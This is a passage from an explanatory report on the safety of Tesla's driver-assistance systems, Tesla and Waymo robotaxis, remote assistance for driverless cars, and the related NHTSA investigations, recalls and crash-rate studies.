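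NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. In the other cars it tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered by hand and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver.

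### A recall by software update

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, it added more attention checks when drivers use Autosteer outside motorways or approach traffic lights and stop signs, and it eventually suspends drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

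On the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes that involved updated cars and fitted the three earlier groups. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also reports Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This is a poor way to prevent misuse, because the drivers most likely to misuse the system may also be the least likely to choose stricter checks.

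PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered, and found that warnings began at no different a time in cars with the update than in cars without it. These tests did not measure how well the update worked when the camera could see the driver. The count of 20 crashes is not enough to judge whether the recall reduced the risk, because that also depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

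Frontal crashes have continued since then. At 3:54 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry that was blocking two lanes of Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida. The crash killed two of the car's passengers and a man who had stopped to help. Traffic was probably light at that hour. Tesla reported a speed of 71 mph before the crash and confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which cites the car news site Electrek. Tesla withheld the software version, so the public record does not show whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

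### Red lights, wrong lanes and fog

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how FSD responds to traffic signals and lane markings in about 2.9 million cars. Xinhua reported 58 incidents at the time, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing into lanes for oncoming traffic.

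Complaints had risen to 62 by December. NHTSA then gave Tesla a five-week extension, until late February 2026, to answer its questions, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding.

Many of the drivers involved in accidents said that the car gave no warning before behaving erratically, and a Level 2 system does not have to give one. If a car slows for a red light and then sets off again, the driver may have less than a second to understand what is happening. Even an attentive driver could fail to prevent a crash in that time, so better driver monitoring would not be enough.

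The other main FSD investigation concerns how the system performs in fog, sun glare and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. By then, it had linked nine crashes to the problem and was examining six more.

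FSD includes software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA found signs that this software could miss poor visibility or warn too late. Just Auto reports that in several of the crashes, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. The investigation was still under way in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

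Fog makes human supervision particularly difficult because it affects the driver's view as well as the car's. At 70 mph with 80 m of visibility, a stationary car comes into view 2.6 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the driver must brake hard at least 2.0 seconds before impact, which leaves 0.6 seconds to react. A warning when the stationary car comes into view is too late to prevent a crash. The car would have to warn the driver when visibility begins to fall, or slow down by itself.

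A third investigation concerns how Tesla reports its crashes, as Electrek noted in March 2026. NHTSA relies partly on these reports to decide which crashes to examine.

### Stopping in a live lane

The investigations mostly concern cars that drove on when they should have stopped, but in two fatal crashes in October 2025, Teslas had stopped in moving traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

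The first was in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. A 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a middle lane of Interstate 4, and a lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The second was in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, when a pickup truck ran into the back of a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway. Both Tesla drivers died. Like the Honda in San Antonio, each Tesla was the stationary vehicle in its crash.

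Tesla's reports give the car's speed as zero and confirm that driver assistance was engaged. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. Manufacturers must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the reports do not prove that the automation stopped the car.

One suspected cause is "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. NHTSA investigated this in 695,000 Teslas and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action. Drivers typically complained of losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) identified no collisions, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. Complaints had become rare, with three in the first half of 2026.

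Such slowdowns can be harmless on an open road but dangerous in dense traffic. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by the delay. With a loss of 20 mph (9 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, it shrinks by about 13 m. This is acceptable if the gap was 45 m, but a gap of 15 m would shrink to about 2 m.

Phantom braking alone is a poor explanation for the two fatal stops, because the drivers who complained of it usually pressed the accelerator and drove on, as anyone awake could have done. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the drivers in the fatal crashes may have been asleep or ill, and the system may have stopped their cars because they did not respond. The investigation covered only cars from 2021 and 2022, so it does not rule out a different fault in a 2020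 model.

If so, the software worked as Tesla designed it to, and the result was still fatal. UN Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 systems that operate at higher speeds to be able to change lanes before stopping, and a Level 2 car with that ability should also try to reach the hard shoulder. Both crashes happened at night, and the one in Mesa was probably in light traffic. Reaching the shoulder would have been harder in dense traffic.

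### When the driver overrides the car

In June 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, sped down a residential street at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The NTSB reported in July that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press. He had told the police that he had been using FSD, and the crash at first looked like a failure of the automation. NHTSA is also looking into the crash.

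The finding suggests that the software was not to blame, although it does not explain why he pressed the pedal; he may have meant to brake. The case also shows why the fact that a system was engaged is weak evidence about the cause of a crash. In Katy, the recorded pedal position contradicted the driver's account, but the public has no comparable data for the stops in Florida and Arizona.

The accelerator override lets a driver cancel phantom braking before the vehicle behind gets too close, but it also lets a driver mistakenly override a system that might have driven safely. Regulation No. 157 allows Level 3 systems to limit dangerous pedal input. The same limit could also help at Level 2 when the driver presses the pedal to the floor on a residential street. This limit would have to be narrow, because the driver must still be able to correct the car when its sensors are wrong.

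### Regulation No. 171 and Europe's decision

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop. Under No. 171, the driver must deal with whatever the system misses, even in urgent conflicts, so good driver monitoring matters much more than under No. 157.

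The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026, but the Dutch authority kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to Popa. Outsiders therefore can't check how the authority assessed city driving or whether it accepted the driver monitoring that American regulators had criticised in Autopilot.

In early September 2026, the EU-wide decision was still pending, with a vote due in October. Approvals under UN regulations normally do not need a vote. This approval presumably does because parts of FSD go beyond what the regulation covers, and one country's exemption for such features does not automatically apply in the others.

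### Monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in 2025, in Model Y cars with an employee on board as a safety monitor. The monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and could tell the car to stop or pull over, but could not reach the steering wheel or pedals. Monitors could therefore prevent some collisions by stopping the car, but could not steer around an obstacle or accelerate away from a vehicle coming from the side.

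At parking speed, a stop command is often enough. A car moving at 5 mph (8 km/h) covers 2.2 m in the second it might take the monitor to react, then stops within about 30 cm. At 53 mph (85 km/h), the car travels about 59 m during the same reaction time and hard braking. In dense traffic, stopping may also be the wrong response. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that early passengers' videos showed robotaxis braking suddenly and one driving in a lane for oncoming traffic. A car that stops in that lane, instead of leaving it, may still be facing oncoming vehicles.

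Some robotaxis still carry a human backup, but others have no supervisor on board. The two-seat Cybercab, which Tesla put into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, normally has no steering wheel or pedals. On 19 November it reached Dallas, where Model Y robotaxis had operated without supervision since April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

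By November, NHTSA's file on driverless operation contained 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that the median speed before these crashes was 1 mph and that none happened on a highway. Four involved Cybercabs, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In one, a Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large pothole full of water. In two others, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab, and a monitor could hardly have prevented those crashes.

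Four more Cybercabs, all with steering wheels, crashed in September while test drivers were supervising them at Level 2. One hit a passenger car in Philadelphia after travelling at 53 mph, and two of the other crashes caused injuries. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions, so we cannot tell whether the test drivers noticed the conflicts or tried to intervene. The low speeds in the robotaxi service are reassuring for its passengers, but we can infer little from them about how the cars would cope with fast, dense traffic.

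NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day the Cybercab entered service. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency put the number of cars at about 1,000 and asked how Tesla established that they meet federal safety standards. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and one of the standards requires a foot control for the brakes. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption for its cars, which also lack driver controls, while Tesla declared that the Cybercab complied.

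In November, the inquiry became a dispute about secrecy when Tesla asked NHTSA to treat its reply to the agency's 21 questions as confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply contained no information. A guide for emergency crews is public, and *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* (UA.News) describes how crews can move a Cybercab using its touchscreen after a camera has checked their identification. NHTSA has not said that the car breaks any standard.

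NHTSA is also considering a separate petition from September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones.

### Tesla's case for supervision

Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. It also says that FSD is far safer than human driving, a claim that depends on its published crash rates.

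A strong argument for this position is that a supervised car has two chances to avoid each crash, because the driver can correct the automation and the automation can detect hazards the driver misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car would run one red light in 1,000 and that the driver fails to correct 20% of these mistakes. Together they would run one in 5,000. If a person driving alone runs one in 2,000, supervised driving is safer even though the supervising driver is often inattentive.

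The calculation assumes that the driver is equally likely to correct every kind of mistake. If half of the car's mistakes happen in fog or glare, where the driver misses 80% of them, the pair run one red light in 2,000 and lose their advantage. A similar problem arises when the car makes a mistake too suddenly for anyone to correct. Tesla's case therefore depends on when the automation fails as well as how often.

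Critics also dispute Tesla's evidence and its view of responsibility. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter calling the company's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. NHTSA had concluded in 2024 that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable, so instructions to pay attention were not enough.

The critics are right about Autopilot. Its drivers were responsible for watching the road, but Tesla could have predicted that many would stop, and its checks did not prevent this. The case against FSD is less settled because NHTSA has not finished its investigations. Tesla could strengthen its argument by publishing how often FSD drivers intervene in city traffic, how much time they have left when they do, and how often they intervene too late.

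## Remote assistance for Waymo's driverless cars

When a robotaxi has no monitor on board, the only people who can help it in traffic are usually far away. Waymo employs remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars but do not drive them. This can work when a car detects that it needs help and can wait several seconds. It worked badly during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when too many cars sent requests at once. It also offers little protection when a car drives into a closed freeway lane without detecting the closure.

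Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Their replies describe the job differently. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents answer one question and then move on to another car.

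### From a question to an answer

A Waymo car that comes up behind a delivery lorry in a city lane, and cannot determine whether the lorry is parked or waiting for the traffic ahead, may send a request to remote assistance. Nobody has been watching the car before then. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send these requests in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if they could proceed confidently without an answer.

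Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent qualified for that type of question. The letter does not describe the agent's screen. Zoox says in its own reply that its staff can see and hear what the car does and can see its planned next move. A Waymo agent who has to find a way around a lorry presumably needs a similar view.

The agent then answers a simple question, such as whether the cabin is empty or clean, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect and can use, delay or reject it. Waymo cites a video in which a car postponed a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

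Waymo puts the average time from request to response at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time. The car continues to drive or wait during this time, and Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In the example, the lorry may drive off before the answer arrives.

The car keeps control of its brakes and steering because the agent's information goes out of date quickly. If an agent takes five seconds to approve a path, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves 42 m. On an empty street the path will probably still be clear, but in dense traffic another car may well have filled the gap. The car also has to remain safe if the connection fails. Waymo says its cars can then continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

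### Why an agent cannot prevent a collision

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task. A suggested path can still strongly affect where a car goes, so the boundary isn't always obvious to an outsider. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, visited one of its sites and checked whether the work counted as assistance. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidelines.

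Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, moving 10 m would take about 11 seconds. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. They can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an analysis of the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla adds that they can take control only when the car is stationary. A car moving at 10 mph would be too slow to rejoin fast traffic, so this is mainly useful for recovering a stuck car.

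Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement from the same day as the letter, gives the company's median one-way transmission delay as 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The table adds the return transmission and a human response time of 1.14 seconds, the average in the manufacturers' road data. The last two columns show how far the car travels before the answer arrives.

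| Where the person sits | Transmission both ways | Time until the answer arrives | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | 0 s | 1.14 s | 16 m | 33 m |
| In an American centre | 0.30 s | 1.44 s | 20 m | 42 m |
| In an overseas centre | 0.50 s | 1.64 s | 23 m | 48 m |

If a van pulls out and stops 14 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will hit it in one second unless it brakes. An agent overseas would respond 0.64 seconds after the impact, and one in the United States 0.44 seconds after it. Both figures assume that the agent is already looking at the right car, so actual responses could be later. Under the cut-in formula in UN Regulation No. 157, an automated car must be braking within 0.35 seconds.

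Faster connections would not let remote agents prevent imminent collisions, because a person would react too late even with no transmission delay. Waymo says that its agents have no role in real-time collision avoidance.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. About half of the workforce was in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half was in two cities in the Philippines. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. Only this team can move a stopped car, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star.

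These numbers make it implausible that people are secretly driving the cars. If all 3,000 cars were in service, 70 agents working nonstop could give each car at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. Requests could still be frequent, since 1.4 minutes is enough for eight ten-second requests.

Agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record, speak English at an upper-intermediate level and pass drug tests. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. All agents, wherever they work, must pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. Waymo randomly tests 45% of them for drugs and alcohol every three months, and an agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to live work.

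The agents' attention is easier to manage than a supervising driver's. Agents receive a specific question, answer it and can log out when tired, while a Level 2 driver has to keep looking for a hazard that rarely appears. Waymo also bans personal devices from the operations floor. However, an agent joins in the middle of a situation and has to understand it within seconds, without the driver's chance to see how the traffic developed.

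### The objections in Congress

The Philippine centres became a political issue on 4 February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, mentioned them at a Senate hearing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Markey's concerns about safety, national security and privacy. In a letter of 16 February, Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, also urged the transportation secretary to investigate "remote vehicle operators" abroad (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Waymo disputes that description because its agents do not operate the vehicles.

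Markey argues that distance increases delay and that dangerous situations can develop within tenths of a second. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Its figures still show an extra 100 milliseconds each way when the agents are abroad, but that hardly matters for advice that takes several seconds to prepare. Motional, whose staff are in the United States, reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from car to agent, which is slower than Waymo's link to the Philippines. Markey has a better point about missing data, because he asked for the worst-case delay as well as the average and Waymo gave only medians, which don't show how long the slowest messages take.

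Markey's office warns that foreign centres may be subject to foreign laws and weaker data protection. Waymo says it encrypts the connection, restricts what each account can do and designs the car to reject unsafe guidance from anyone. An attacker who gained access could therefore presumably give a car bad advice but not steer it. This limits the danger but does not remove it, because many cars could receive the same bad advice at once.

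Waymo was also the only company of the seven where a large share of agents had no American driving licence. Markey regards a licence as the minimum for anyone who influences a car on American roads. Waymo's training and tests for each type of request are probably a better measure of an agent's competence than a general licence. But outsiders cannot check how good that training is, and an American licence would at least be a common minimum.

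All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the raw number would mean little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It could have addressed this by publishing only the number of requests that an agent answered and the share of answers that changed the car's plan, which Markey had also asked for. These figures would be useful even though remote assistance is neither new nor scandalous, as the transport newsletter Changing Lanes argues.

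The most serious objection is to the claim that a car will reject bad advice. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Markey's office reports that the NTSB found the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The office asks whether a slow connection or the agent's lack of an American licence might have contributed. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the error, because a bus takes much longer to load children.

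The case shows a weakness in the safeguard. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but when it asks about a scene it cannot interpret, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. The car's check should therefore catch advice that would cause an immediate collision more reliably than a mistake about what a signal means.

Remote advice does not fully explain the school-bus problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) records that in November 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars the next month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in the driving software that could cause a car to set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether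 the software update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Markey's office announced plans for a law on the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delay and reporting. The reporting requirement seems the most valuable, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell how often cars receive wrong advice.

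### When many cars ask at once

Remote assistance can fail if too few agents are on duty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. The resulting 2,000 minutes of work per hour would keep about 33 agents busy.

A company needs more than 33 agents because requests do not arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random, then with 35 agents on duty about 70% of them would have to wait, according to a standard call-centre formula (Erlang C). With 50 agents, about 0.5% would.

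If an event across the city raised requests fivefold, to 10,000 an hour or 167 a minute, answering them without delay would take about 167 agents. Fifty agents could answer only 50 a minute, so the backlog would grow by about 117 a minute. After five minutes, nearly 600 requests would be waiting, and the agents would need almost 12 minutes to answer them before reaching a new one.

The backlog cannot keep growing at this rate, because a waiting car sends no further requests. If every car must stand still until it gets an answer, the 50 agents release 50 cars a minute, and each drives for six minutes on average before its next request. The fleet then settles at about 300 cars driving and 700 standing, with each car waiting for 14 minutes out of every 20.

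Hiring over 100 extra agents for such events would be expensive, so it may be better to reduce the number of questions. If the cars resolved 80% of them without an agent, 50 people could again handle the remaining 33 a minute.

A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

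Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests and a backlog. Waymo says the delayed responses sometimes added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

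Waymo acknowledges that delayed confirmations from remote assistance contributed to the congestion, but it attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals. It does not say how many cars waited, for how long, or how much of the congestion they caused.

The average workload does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed one minute of an agent's time, the work would have kept about 23 agents busy for five hours, far fewer than the 70 on duty two months later. Many requests must have arrived within a short period, taken much longer than a minute or come from cars that never got across. Perhaps only some of the agents were qualified to answer them.

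The delays could also reinforce each other in dense traffic. A car waiting at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it, some of which may also be robotaxis. In a comment on the power cut, Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them could require moving particular cars first. An agent who handles one car at a time may not know which one to release first.

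Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It said it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue for confirmation checks but removes a human check from some crossings. Whether that is safe depends on how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

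### Freeway closures and a police traffic break

During the power cut, the cars at least detected that they might need help. A car that confidently misjudges a situation may not send a request at all, which appears to be the main difficulty in the freeway cases of 2026.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

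If one lane closes on a three-lane road carrying 12 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the density in the other two rises to 18 at the same speed, which is about where fast traffic becomes unstable. Software that has not recognised the closure may mistake a gap between the cones for free road, although workers on foot may be behind them.

Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 cars. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one. According to the recall report, freeway operation resumed on 25 June, while SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that passenger service resumed at the end of July, beginning in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

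Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the best-known of them to 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

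The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in what is called a traffic break, so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo car tried to get past the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), apparently a republished news report.

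On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo proves it has corrected the problem. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, as it confirmed in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It kept operating on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

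Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes. Waymo had not yet found a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways until it did. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns junctions where police or emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

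It is not publicly known whether remote staff advised the cars before they entered the closed lanes or tried to pass the traffic break. The only specific claim concerns a ride in May, when passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped through a construction zone while police chased it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that Slade's second video showed a remote operator taking over beforehand. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and it conflicts with Waymo's statement that it has no remote drivers. An agent might have given the car advice, which a passenger could easily mistake for control.

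It is also unclear whether agents could have intervened. Waymo's agents wait for requests, and nothing would have prompted a car that did not recognise a closure to contact one. The June remedy includes changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered a construction zone. This suggests that agents could do less in April and May, but the recall report does not explain what the changes added. It is not known whether anyone used the new capability in November. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the traffic break.

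Remote staff would have had little time to respond in any case. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers about 145 m in five seconds, so an answer after five seconds could not have kept it out of a zone it had just reached, but could still have brought it to a safe stop before it drove much further. Slowing down first would help, since a car at 30 km/h covers only 42 m in that time. If remote staff had recognised the first entry on 18 May and closed that stretch of road to the whole fleet, some of the other six cars might also have stayed out.

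Having agents watch every car would probably not be a good solution. With 3,000 cars and five cars per person, Waymo would need 600 people on duty instead of 70, and they would face the same boredom as Level 2 drivers. Warnings from the authorities look more practical. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules let local emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and that any car already inside must leave. The rules also introduce standards for remote staff. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' adoption on 28 April. A patrol officer who starts a traffic break at short notice may not have time to arrange a restriction, so the car still has to recognise the patrol cars itself.

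### After an impact

Remote staff have a clearer role after a crash, when a car has stopped and somebody must decide what happens next. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that in October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). The car had stopped after the impact, then tried to pull over by itself while she was underneath it. A California Assembly Transportation Committee document records that Cruise lost its California permits for driverless cars.

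Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but here it caused further harm. Remote staff could hardly have stopped the manoeuvre once it began, because a car at 10 km/h covers 6 m in about two seconds. An agent would have had to receive the images, realise that a person was trapped and send an instruction within that time. A human check is useful in such a case only if the car waits for the answer before moving.

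Waymo says in its letter that a collision alert reaches staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. This procedure is not entirely reassuring, because Waymo does not explain how the car would establish that nobody is trapped.

A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 was handled better. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit a child near an elementary school. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had walked away from the car with minor injuries. Waiting like this may block a lane in dense traffic, but on a city street it is more important to make sure that nobody is under the car.

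## Crash rates with and without a supervising human

Determining whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver takes crash rates over many millions of miles, not a single collision like the one in Santa Monica. Automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver has not, roughly halves rear-end crashes. Researchers have found little evidence that partial automation with a supervising driver prevents more crashes than emergency braking alone. According to Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. They have not driven enough miles to show whether they also have fewer fatal crashes.

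| Arrangement | Who resolves the conflict | Data | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The driver, or the car if the driver is late | Police reports from 16 US states and equipment records for 98 million vehicles | Cars without the feature | 49% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Partial automation, BMW and Nissan | The car or the supervising driver | Insurance claims and crash records | Cars with crash avoidance features such as emergency braking | No clear extra benefit |
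| Partial automation, Tesla | The car or the supervising driver | Tesla's own records | Teslas without Autopilot in use | About six times the distance between crashes, with no adjustment for road type |
| Driverless operation, Waymo | The car, with occasional remote advice | Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes |

### When the car brakes for the driver

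The largest study of emergency braking comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool safety data. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* matched equipment records from nine manufacturers with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it (PARTS, 2025). The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

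Researchers often do not know how far each car drove, so many such studies use crashes that the feature cannot prevent as a baseline. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, while cars with it do so 500 times. The feature then seems to have prevented half of the collisions with the vehicle ahead. This method also partly adjusts for traffic, because cars that spend more time in queues are hit from behind more often. PARTS has since published a separate analysis that uses the mileage of individual vehicles, according to NHTSA's list of PARTS reports.

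The effect on injuries appears to be larger still, which makes sense because braking too late to prevent a crash can still make it less severe. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers the same model years, and MITRE summarises its result as up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The newest study, from General Motors and the University of Michigan, found a 57% reduction for emergency braking, based on more than 700,000 police-reported crashes of GM vehicles from 2020 to 2024. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a much smaller reduction of 14% for lane keeping assistance.

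Carmakers helped to produce all of these studies, but the results agree well and the data sets are very large. The PARTS study counted a car as equipped if it left the factory with the feature, whether or not the feature was on at the time. If some drivers had switched it off, the 49% figure slightly understates its effect when on.

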